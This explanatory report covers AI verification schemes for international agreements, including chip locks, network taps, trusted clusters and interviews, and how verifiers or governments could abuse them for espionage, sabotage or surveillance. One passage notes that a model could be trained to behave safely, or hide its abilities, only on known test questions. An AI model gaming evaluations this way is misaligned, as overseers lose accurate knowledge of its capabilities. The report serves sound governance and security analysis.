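# How AI verification systems could be abused, and the safeguards proposed against it

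## What AI verification systems are and what power they give their operators

AI verification means checking that states and companies follow agreed rules on advanced artificial intelligence. Such rules might require a developer to test whether a powerful model can help build weapons before releasing it, or to stop training a model whose risks nobody can manage. Verifiers need some way to see what happens in the data centres where this work is done. Proposed methods include features inside processors, devices attached to computers, interviews, confidential reports from staff and ordinary espionage. Much of the technology needed does not exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) survey the options in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, and warn that verification without adequate restraint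 could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power.

States have reason to avoid an AI agreement they cannot check, because a state that slows its own AI work while a rival secretly carries on may lose ground and do little to reduce the shared danger. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties fail to cooperate even though both would gain from it. They point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, which new methods of checking missiles helped make possible. Verification can also deter cheating and let an honest party show its honesty, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists.

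Demand for tools of this kind grew in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports his view that agreements with authoritarian governments must address secret non-compliance. Governments have moved more cautiously. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a US–China dialogue in which the two countries would exchange testing practices and set up a channel for incident alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither step requires inspections. At a summit in Shenzhen that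 month, Xi Jinping urged safety coordination while Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Who checks whom, and what they report

The verifier is the state, agency or third party that checks compliance, and the inspected party, called the "Prover" in technical papers, is the state or company it checks. One state can hold both roles, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they checked each other directly in nuclear arms control. A government may also be the inspected party internationally while regulating its own companies. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) acts as a third-party verifier for many states.

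Most of the proposals track compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute comes from AI chips, which are specialised data-centre processors. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that a government can withhold compute and so tie verification to enforcement. Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. This threshold limits the room for government overreach by exempting smaller users, but it also leaves some dangerous small-scale uses unchecked.

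Verification would begin with a confidential declaration of the large computing clusters the inspected party owns and the work it runs on them. The information about the work is by far the more sensitive, since it would cover model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), training code and data, and usage data, including what people type into a model and what it returns. The verifier would then have to establish four things: that the inspected party did the work it declared, that this work meets the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters remain hidden. Baker and colleagues assume technology that lets the verifier learn the result of a test on the sensitive material without obtaining the model or data itself.

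Enforcement means punishing or preventing a violation. The IAEA separates it from verification: the agency checks for violations and refers apparent ones to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. The boundary is less clear with AI, since a chip that blocks forbidden work both verifies and enforces. Information gathered for verification can also be used for enforcement. Baker and colleagues include cyber and physical attacks among the possible responses to a serious violation, and a list of data-centre locations would help anyone planning such an attack. They also suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence could escalate by demanding a temporary pause of a computing cluster. If the agreement let mere suspicion trigger the pause, a verifier could interrupt a competitor's work even without a technical off switch.

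### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide AI verification systems into six layers. A full version of any one layer could, in principle, check compliance on its own, and combining several would make cheating harder.

The on-chip layer uses features built into AI chips. Secure boot is meant to let only approved system software run, and confidential computing is meant to run an agreed program on secret data without exposing the data. Both already exist. Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. Using these features to police an agreement is still a proposal. Chips would sign certificates recording which code and data produced a given model or output, and secure boot would prevent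 the owner from skipping or deleting a certificate. Developers have released a limited version of the certificates, but it doesn't guarantee that none are missing. Another proposal would make chips block forbidden work, for instance by requiring an operating licence, which is a signed digital permission that expires. Without a valid licence, the chip would slow down or stop.

Network taps would sit outside the chips and copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or individual chips, so that an analyst could compare the traffic with the declared work. They are useful only if the inspected party leaves that traffic unencrypted or shares the key. The most thorough taps would also require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. A related proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), is a secure processor attached to AI chips that would verify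 or enforce compliance with rules on their use.

Analog sensors would measure physical traces such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. The verifier would use these readings to estimate how much computing took place and check whether the declared work accounts for it. The readings alone cannot show what the chips computed, so the proposal pairs them with a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides secure and that only agreed results may leave. The verifier could re-run random segments of a declared training job there and check whether they reproduce the claimed results. Baker and colleagues say that suitable taps and sensors still need to be engineered, unless existing products prove adequate. A precise system might need a device for every data-centre AI chip, which means millions of devices.

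The other three layers depend mainly on people. A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence, meet verifiers regularly and report violations, perhaps anonymously or for a reward. In interviews, verifiers would ask staff narrow, agreed questions and look for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies would go on using human sources, intercepted communications and hacking, with or without the inspected party's consent. All three layers have precedents in regulation or arms control, but formal whistleblower and interview programmes for an international AI agreement are still proposals, while national intelligence already operates. These layers are more effective when more people would have to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Automating AI research could reduce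 those numbers.

Experts disagree about how soon the technical layers could work. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The experts behind the UN brief could not agree on hardware-based checks between states, and their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years. That leaves little prospect of checking one understanding from Shenzhen, which by Bessent's account was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

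### What each component gives its operator

Baker and colleagues warn of target lists, hidden spying or sabotage functions, hostile use of chip locks, and abusive lie detection. The other abuses in the table follow from what each component would let its operator see or do.

| Component | What its operator learns | What its operator can stop | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Sites and owners of large clusters; models, code and usage data if confidentiality fails | Nothing directly | Choosing military or cyber targets; stealing trade secrets |
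| On-chip logging | Which code, models and data a chip processed, to the extent the design reveals them | System software that the operator declines to approve | Approving spyware; withholding a necessary update |
| Chip locks and operating licences | Which chips seek permission and, in some designs, for what work | Work on any locked chip | Shutting down a rival or critic on a pretext |
| Network taps and flexHEGs | A sample of the traffic between chips | Nothing, if the device only reads; forbidden work, if it also enforces | Hidden functions for espionage or sabotage |
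| Analog sensors | Power use, and the timing and scale of work | Nothing, if the sensor cannot interfere | Tracking a competitor's large projects; hidden functions |
| Trusted clusters | Agreed test results; the secret inputs if security fails | A release that depends on a test result | Leaking models; falsifying or delaying results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff accounts of suspected violations | Nothing directly | Recruiting informants on unrelated secrets; planting false reports |
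| Interviews | Staff knowledge, including accidental disclosures | Nothing directly | Straying beyond the agreed questions; coercive lie detection |
| National intelligence | Whatever sources, intercepts and hacking can reach | Nothing through verification itself | Using compliance as a cover for wider spying; selective evidence |

Baker and colleagues consider the risk of sharing site lists tolerable, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar danger of targeting. Theft of model weights would be worse in one respect, because the thief could use them immediately. More reliable lie detection would strengthen interviews, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because it could be abused.

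### Five kinds of abuser

A rival state acting as verifier has the most obvious motive for abuse. Its inspectors and devices would enter facilities that its intelligence services already want to penetrate, which was also a concern in earlier arms control. It might look for model weights, map weak points for a later attack, or make accusations to slow a competitor. Reciprocal inspection offers some restraint because each side has devices in the other's data centres, but it does not protect a country that is inspected without inspecting anyone in return.

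A government can also use a verification system against its own citizens. If declarations include usage data, an official who can read them may learn what people asked an AI system about their health or politics. The inspected company may have little reason to resist on its users' behalf, particularly if the same government licenses its business. Confidentiality between states does not solve this problem, because a scheme could keep a company's secrets from a foreign rival and still reveal them to domestic police.

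Chip vendors and other key holders have a less visible form of power. In typical secure-boot systems the vendor approves the software, so it can use its cryptographic keys to control what runs on machines it has already sold. The vendor might misuse that power for commercial reasons, or its home government might compel it to. Baker and colleagues suggest that a distrusted vendor's authority could pass to a chosen verifier, but that verifier would then be able to misuse it.

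People within a verifying body may have different aims, and a small group of them could sell confidential data, falsify a test result, or approve its allies' computing while blocking everyone else's. Such abuse becomes more tempting as control becomes more centralized, especially if a few people can send the same command to many devices. Baker and colleagues propose disconnecting monitoring devices from the internet in many cases, which would make it harder to send such commands.

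An outside attacker, such as a criminal group or an intelligence service, could break into the system and acquire whatever access the legitimate operator has, including access to a shut-off mechanism that only honest officials are meant to use. Past failures of security hardware make this a concern. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and its competitor AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies.

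### Information, disabling and control of the rules

What these abusers could do depends on the kind of power the system provides. One kind, power from information, comes with all verification, because checking means learning something. A thief can exploit that information without being noticed, and the owner of a stolen model cannot take back what the thief has learned. The relevant limits are on what the verifier collects, what information leaves the site and who may use it afterwards.

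A verifier has the power to disable computation when its system can stop the computation, or when its findings oblige someone else to stop it. The use of this power is harder to hide, but the damage may come before any appeal. Designers can give a verifier access to information without giving it this power. In one arrangement that Baker and colleagues outline, a small set of the inspected party's own chips would grant operating licences, and the verifier could watch the process but not block it.

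Someone who can change the rules has even more power because, as Baker and colleagues note, the infrastructure for running tests could stay the same whatever the rule. For example, a system that searches training data for prohibited biological sequences could search it for banned political writing if someone replaced the test. In flexHEG proposals, each device enforces a set of machine-readable rules, called a ruleset, that can't be changed without cryptographic signatures from designated states or blocs, called approvers. Requiring several approvers would prevent any one of them from changing the rules alone. A baseline ruleset, the minimum set of computations that a device would always allow, would limit what the approvers could forbid even if they all agreed.

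## How inspections and monitoring could serve spying and surveillance

Verification exposes other secrets along with evidence of compliance, because the same machines, buildings and people hold both. A foreign intelligence service would want those secrets, and so would a government that wanted to watch its own citizens.

### What could leak at each step

A spy could learn the most from the declaration. Baker and colleagues would have developers declare their weights, code and data. Developers would also report intermediate results of their computations and how fully they use their hardware, because later checks need both. They use "code" to mean mainly the training algorithms, which include the model's architecture, the optimisation method and its settings. A thief could run the existing model with stolen weights and train a better one with stolen algorithms. If confidential computing or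 a similar technology sealed this material during testing, it could leak only through a failure of the technology or a test that revealed more than it should.

Physical monitoring reveals some information even when the model weights stay secure. Power readings may show whether a cluster is training a model or serving customers. *Proving the Negative*, by the Canadian AI professor Mark Daley (2026), describes a hypothetical US–China agreement under which each side declares training runs above a set size. Monitors who checked chip inventories, connections and network traffic to verify those declarations could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities support national-security work.

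Even a bare certificate of compliance reveals a little, and a long series of them might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Analysts could combine this with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, then keep the records and study them again years later with better AI systems. The inspected party therefore has to guess how useful its disclosures will be to future analysts. This is Daley's reasoning about a hypothetical agreement, and nobody has yet measured how much a real one would reveal.

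Site visits also expose a data centre's layout, because an inspector has to learn the floor plan to confirm that there are no hidden rooms. The supplementary measures that Baker and colleagues suggest include cameras, suppliers' documents and inspections during construction to rule out such rooms, a practice they borrow from the IAEA.

### Site lists as target lists

An adversary might pick targets from a list of declared sites. Baker and colleagues respond that the superpowers exchanged the locations of their nuclear bases, and that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the risk. The exchange is good evidence that rivals will sometimes accept such a disclosure, but weaker evidence that the disclosure is harmless, because the superpowers often already knew the locations. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the nuclear agreements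 before the 1987 treaty covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could monitor without the other side's help.

Large data centres, like missile silos, are hard to hide because they are big buildings with conspicuous power supplies. A list of locations would therefore reveal less about them than about a cluster inside a military base or one spread across several ordinary-looking sites. In both cases, an attacker could use capacity figures to work out which few sites to hit first. A nuclear power can try to deter a strike on its data centres by threatening to retaliate, but a small country that hosts rented chips may have no means of retaliating.

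### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could save money by agreeing on the likely outcome without building the weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely do this because inspectors who see enough to be reassured may also see how to win a war. They say fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why such agreements are rare, since a state could always prove its compliance by admitting inspectors everywhere.

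Their mathematical model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it and can respond by arming or attacking. In each period, secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success becomes obvious to everyone. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*, which rises as the other state opens itself to inspection. Cheating does not pay when

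*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *S* is the value the agreement saves by avoiding arms and conflict, *G* is what the cheat gains from new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and *δ* is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheat would lose, multiplied by the chance that the attempt is detected. The right side is the expected gain from trying. The condition sets a minimum level of openness. A more valuable weapon raises *G*, so inspection has to reveal more to deter the cheat.

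There is also a maximum level of inspection that the inspected state will accept. Inspection may improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict, for example by showing it where to strike. If the improvement is large enough, the watching state would rather attack than honour the agreement, and the other state, foreseeing this, refuses inspection. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Without the military side effect, in the model, an agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could accept perfect inspection at no risk.

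The severity of the conflict between inspection and secrecy depends on what other secrets are kept near what is being inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear explosive material, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on building it into weapons, which might take them into many military bases. AI computing falls somewhere between the two. Its installations are large and can be counted, but Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

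A state may want to hide its weaknesses from inspectors as much as its strengths. Between the world wars, British officials opposed inspection of land and air forces partly because it would reveal how low their stocks of war material had fallen, which would undermine France's confidence in Britain's promise to defend it. A state that had exaggerated its supply of working AI chips would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

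Better-designed inspections can reduce the risk of spying, as the history of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then concluded that it could not accept them itself, since Soviet inspectors might study its stealth technology and industrial processes. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. American officials accepted the risk that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

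Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls filterability. He means that evidence of compliance should be separable from all other information, and that the inspected party should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that filtering would work against a determined state.

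Soviet politics also changed, as leaders came to believe that their military was resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader, can make rivals willing to risk intensive verification. The maximum in the model therefore depends partly on governments' judgement, which can be wrong. Coe and Vaynman's historical cases cover almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure shows how much was at stake in the cases, not how many negotiations failed because of spying fears.

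### Three inspections a year or seven

In the early 1960s, seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. American negotiators wanted the right to visit the site of a suspicious signal. One of them recalls in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), an oral history from a US diplomatic association, that they would accept no plan without that right. Soviet leaders saw such visits as an opening for Western espionage. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three inspections in August 1960, while the Americans suggested 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

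The gap later narrowed. In a letter of 28 December 1962, Kennedy (1963) welcomed Nikita Khrushchev's readiness to accept on-site inspection in principle and said it was essential to a reliable agreement, quite apart from the concerns of Congress. By February the United States was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was hinting that it would accept two or three. According to ACDA (2025), an official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the United States and Britain formally proposed seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations on 1 April, with procedures for the visits. The Soviet Union would not accept more than three stations. Later that month, The Press' *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963), a newspaper report, described inspection as the main obstacle to an agreement.

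The August 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. It left out underground tests, and the Soviet Union then withdrew its offer of inspections. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, judges that the treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms by making underground testing routine.

Fear of spying explains only part of this failure. A government prepared to admit three foreign teams a year has already accepted some espionage, and admitting seven would not have increased the danger much. *Towards a Test Ban*, published in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, made much the same point at the time, arguing that the difference had no qualitative significance for either country. Daley observes that neither number was based on seismology. Each reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should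 tolerate. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

American opponents of a complete nuclear test ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and the opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. Daley expects similar disputes over AI. If a state restricts access because it fears spying, the other side will be less certain that it is complying, and domestic critics there can use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive access. Such a dispute might end as it did in 1963, with rules for the activities that outsiders can easily observe and none for those that would require a visit.

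### The UN inspections in Iraq

In Iraq, the spying was more than a suspicion. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to verify that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction after the 1991 Gulf War. Intrusive inspections were strongly justified because Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and for years afterwards it hid most of its biological weapons programme, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

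Meanwhile, the United States was running a covert campaign to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters and opposition groups. They cite stronger evidence for the infiltration than for how the CIA used it.

In Iraq, weapons inspections could also reveal how Saddam Hussein was protected. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to include them, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its officers about hidden documents could also learn how to get past his guards.

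Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings later showed that he and his officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sensitive sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that regime security might also explain it. Iraq had in fact suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

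The inspections could never establish whether Iraq had disarmed, because Iraq would not grant enough access to prove it, and other governments took its refusals as evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that this contributed to the 2003 war, and that the war would have been avoided without the conflict between transparency and security. The recordings support the first conclusion better than the second, since the United States was trying to remove Saddam and Iraq did intend to rearm.

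UNSCOM also weakens the case for neutral inspectors as a complete remedy. Coe and Vaynman accept that a third party can, in principle, look at everything and report only whether a state has complied, but they cite UNSCOM as an example of how an adversary can penetrate such a body. An AI inspectorate would probably face the same danger, because it would need specialists from the few countries that build advanced systems, and might also need those countries' intelligence. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected state accompany inspectors throughout a visit. These escorts can stop an inspector from planting a device, but the inspector will still remember details such as a site's floor plan.

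### Cloud reporting and workload logs

A government that wants to watch its own citizens can require the necessary disclosures by law. In the agreement Daley imagines, national law would require laboratories and cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power) to keep tamper-evident records of how customers and staff used the chips. Baker and colleagues would likewise require cloud providers to declare their large clusters and what runs on them. Both proposals are meant for checking states and major developers, but they could also result in the monitoring of individual customers.

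The exemption for small-scale computing protects fewer people than it seems to. A popular chatbot would exceed the threshold even if each person used it only a little, so its developer's declarations would cover what ordinary people typed. The exemption would apply to a small company running its own model but not to a large company's customers.

The search for hidden training also covers people who have nothing to do with AI. A provider must account for nearly all the computing in its cluster to show that no undeclared run took place, and Baker and colleagues include non-AI work among the declarations that need checking. A university running a climate simulation, or a newspaper searching leaked documents, could appear in the provider's records. A developer might also evade the threshold by splitting one large run among many small customer accounts. To catch this, the provider would have to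 find out who controlled each account, even for customers who posed no danger.

Reporting duties would give providers a reason to monitor their customers closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that a provider's report could help show that the customer was to blame for a violation, while a failure to report could indicate that the provider was complicit. This is a sensible way to assign blame between states and companies, but a provider would risk punishment for missing a violation and lose little by reporting an innocent customer. It would therefore tend to report every doubtful case, and the government would regularly receive reports about suspected customers without having to request them.

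The danger depends largely on what the logs contain. Even a sparse log of the customer, the number of chips and the hours of use could reveal that an opposition party had rented an unusual amount of computing power before an election. A fuller log could show which program and data the party used. Tamper-evidence makes such logs useful for an agreement because a company cannot quietly alter them, but it would also prevent a provider from quietly deleting them to protect a customer, unless the rules made them expire. No AI agreement with such logs exists yet, so these dangers are inferred from the designs rather than from recorded abuse.

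### Interviews and lie detection

Interviews need no new hardware, so they could begin, and be abused, early in an agreement. Foreign verifiers would meet engineers whom their country's intelligence service might want to recruit. The regular meetings that protect whistleblowers from suppression would also let an intelligence officer learn who was in debt or resented their employer. A scheme that paid for reports would make accepting money seem normal. Restricting interviewers to agreed questions would help prevent direct questions about trade secrets, but it could not stop an officer from noticing an engineer's hesitation or arranging to meet them elsewhere.

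Employees also face a danger from their own government, which can punish them or threaten their families if it knows they spoke to the verifiers. Baker and colleagues expect that a state planning to cheat might limit knowledge of the cheating to a small group under close surveillance. Interviews could therefore lead governments and companies to watch AI staff more closely, including staff with nothing to hide.

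Baker and colleagues do not recommend better lie detection because it could be abused, but they do not say how. A machine that could detect a lie about a training run could presumably also detect one about political loyalty or a journalist's sources. Limits on its use in treaty interviews would not protect a prisoner whom the police questioned with the same equipment. If officials trusted an unreliable machine, they might treat a nervous but honest engineer as a liar. Without better lie detection, however, interviews would still depend on how well people can lie, and Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of interviews unclear.

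### What a right to refuse is worth

FlexHEG devices could in theory avoid much of this exposure. Aarne and Petrie argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that these devices would allow only "deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance". They say the user of the computing power would always know which claim the device was verifying, and could refuse an illegal demand. They would also keep enforcement features out of personal communication devices. They add that information technology already makes surveillance fairly easy for a determined state, and that governments alarmed by AI will probably impose some oversight anyway, perhaps with less privacy.

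A network tap with a hidden function could copy data without the owner's knowledge. A flexHEG that worked as intended would instead produce a signed statement about a specific claim, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed size, and could do so without revealing the exact size. An official could not use it to secretly search a company's work.

A verification agreement depends on penalties for refusing to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie write that verification is effective only if the threat of punishment or retaliation can induce a party to comply and to prove it. In the agreement they describe, the other states would retaliate against a state that failed to provide proof, and would probably stop complying themselves. Baker and colleagues observe that nuclear non-proliferation practice can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make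 refusal a violation in itself. Iraq had a reason to refuse that was unrelated to any weapons, but its refusals still helped to convince Washington that it was hiding weapons.

A company is less able to resist its own government than a state is to resist another state, because a state can retaliate. The government could require proof as a condition of a public contract or a permit to build a data centre, or make refusal a crime. If the chips also needed operating licences, it could refuse to renew them until the company gave in. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government could abuse its power over such licences.

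The device might also make it harder for companies to refuse when officials ask them to prove they have never processed certain material. At present, a company can often truthfully reply that it has no way to prove this. If companies could prove it easily and reliably, they would lose that answer. Once most companies routinely supplied proof, officials could treat the few that declined as suspects.

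Ordinary people may have no right to refuse a check, because that right belongs to the organisation that operates or rents the chips. A chatbot company could consent to a check on its stored conversations on behalf of millions of customers. Someone who typed a medical question into the chatbot does not control the device and may never learn that the company agreed.

Even when a government can compel consent, an official has to make a specific demand, which the company can challenge in court or make public. This could restrain officials in a country with independent judges and a free press, but would do little where the government controls both. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states add safeguards to national laws or constitutions. Designers could also restrict the claims a device can prove, so that even a forced disclosure would reveal the amount of computing but not the content of a conversation.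 This restriction would sacrifice some flexibility, and Aarne and Petrie want a framework that states can adapt as new risks appear.

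## Technical ways to check compliance without exposing secrets

A verifier often needs only a short answer, such as whether a model passed a safety test or whether a training run stayed below an agreed size. Getting that answer, however, requires examining the model or the records of the run. Engineers have proposed several ways for a machine to examine this material and release only the answer. These methods would ease the conflict between transparency and security, but each requires the two sides to take something on trust. Nuclear weapons experts faced the same problem decades earlier.

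### Information barriers in nuclear arms control

A radiation detector can help confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but its detailed readings would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that keeps those readings from the inspector. It encloses the detector and a small computer, which compares the readings with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and turns on a green or red light, which is all the inspector sees. The United States, Russia and the IAEA studied such devices together from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype, but no treaty has yet used one to confirm that an object is a warhead.

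The host country must be sure that the device does not store or transmit the readings, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged the green light. These needs conflict because the host will not let a foreign inspector take home a device that has measured a warhead. One solution is to develop a simple device jointly and make several identical copies. The inspector then picks at random which copy to use and which to take away and dismantle. Such equipment takes a long time to develop. Harack and colleagues note that work on the hardware for checking Soviet missiles under the 1987 treaty began years before the signing.

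### Confidential computing

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain confidential computing through a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could write a short program that takes both balances, names the richer person and deletes the figures. But the owner of the computer might read the balances, or secretly run a different program and report a false answer. Confidential computing is meant to prevent both by running the program inside a secure enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot look into. It works as follows:

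1. During manufacture, the chipmaker burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the chipmaker publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the key's signatures.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Anyone who inspects the memory should find only scrambled data.
3. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the software changes. It then signs a report containing these fingerprints.
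4. Each party rebuilds the software from its public source code, or asks someone it trusts to do so, and checks that the fingerprints match. It also checks that the report contains a fresh random number that it supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The parties then send in their data over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the program, releases the result and shuts down.

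In an AI test, the developer would supply the model and the verifier would supply the questions. The developer may also want to hide the code that runs its model, and the verifier may want to hide the code that scores the answers. Trask and colleagues describe a design in which each side can hide parts of its code, and software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations. These include basic mathematical operations and exclude anything that could send data over a network.

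Both sides have to trust the chipmaker. If its certification keys leaked, an impostor could forge the signed report. The lowest layers of software are also closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild them from source. Trask and colleagues note that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a data-centre operator to use them to target a particular one. They conclude that users can be confident as long as they believe the operator and the chipmaker will not collude. That assumption may seem reasonable to a company testing its model in a commercial cloud, but a Chinese laboratory under inspection might doubt it if the operator and the chipmaker were both American and the US government could put pressure on both.

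The party that launches the enclave can also turn it off. It could therefore interrupt a test if it expected to dislike the result, though it could not read or change the test this way.

FlexHEG devices might eventually do the same job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes tests run at regular intervals during training, with both sides guaranteed that only the results are revealed. Keeping the test questions secret matters because a developer who knew them could train the model to behave safely or hide its abilities on those questions alone.

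### Trusted clusters

A trusted cluster relies more on physical barriers and guards than on a chip's own security features. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers so that it can trust the results. The inspected party controls the space around them. It blocks or monitors every outside connection, supervises the operators and their screens, and checks people for storage devices as they leave. It may also need to enclose the equipment in metal to block radio signals. It has to trust that nobody bribes its guards and that it has found every way information could leak, but it already runs such risks in its own data centres.

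To re-run part of a training job, the verifier may want the same type of chip that the inspected party used, but someone may have altered that chip to give false results. The verifier could instead have the inspected party convert its code to run on chips from a supplier the verifier trusts, or it could simulate the suspect chips in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that simulation takes about 10,000 times the resources of the original computation, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

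The verifier also needs to know that the model in the cluster is the one the developer trained or deployed. Harack and colleagues propose checking this with cryptographic commitments. To commit to a file, the developer hands over a hash of it in advance. The hash does not reveal the file, but the developer cannot later substitute a different file, because its hash would not match.

Equipment that both sides had inspected would produce a stream of commitments to the code, data and results while the developer trained or ran a model in its own data centre. The developer would later encrypt the code, data and results and send them to a data centre that both sides had helped build and secure on neutral territory. Computers there would check the material against the earlier commitments, run the verifier's secret tests, release the test results to both sides and delete the material. If the neutral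 site had no network connection, couriers could bring the encrypted data and the decryption keys separately.

In one variant, the developer's data centre would encrypt each new model with a key from each side, so the developer could not use its own model until the verifier had finished testing and released its key. Harack and colleagues expect this to encourage the developer to resolve any doubts quickly. But a hostile verifier could invent doubts to delay a rival's most expensive model.

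### How much can leak through a guarded exit

Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. An open line carrying 1 gigabit per second could transmit them all in about 2.2 hours. A pass/fail answer carries at most one bit, so a thief receiving 10,000 answers a day would need about 2.2 million years to extract the whole model.

This calculation assumes that only the answers leave the cluster. Their timing could also carry information, so the cluster should release them in batches at fixed times. More detailed results would also increase the amount of information that could leak. A score between 0 and 1,000 carries up to 10 bits, and a written report of a few pages carries many thousands.

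Even a few bits may be sensitive. A single bit can reveal whether a military model has a particular ability. Thirty-three yes/no answers are enough to pick out one person among 8 billion. A thief who had already copied an encrypted model would need only the key, which is commonly 256 bits long. Harack and colleagues describe a verifier comparing its own estimates of a country's electricity grid with the country's confidential declaration. A badly designed comparison could reveal the locations of all the major power loads. The inspected country might also learn how much the verifier's spies already knew.

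The inspected party has to limit what the verifier can ask as well as the size of the answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could let the verifier run a model but not read its individual weights. If the inspected party knows which tests the verifier will run, it can work out some of the expected results in advance and check that the released data contains nothing else. But knowing the tests would also make it easier to cheat on them.

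### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice has a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to Bob because he is colour-blind. Bob hides them behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Alice tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If she is right every time, Bob is convinced that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

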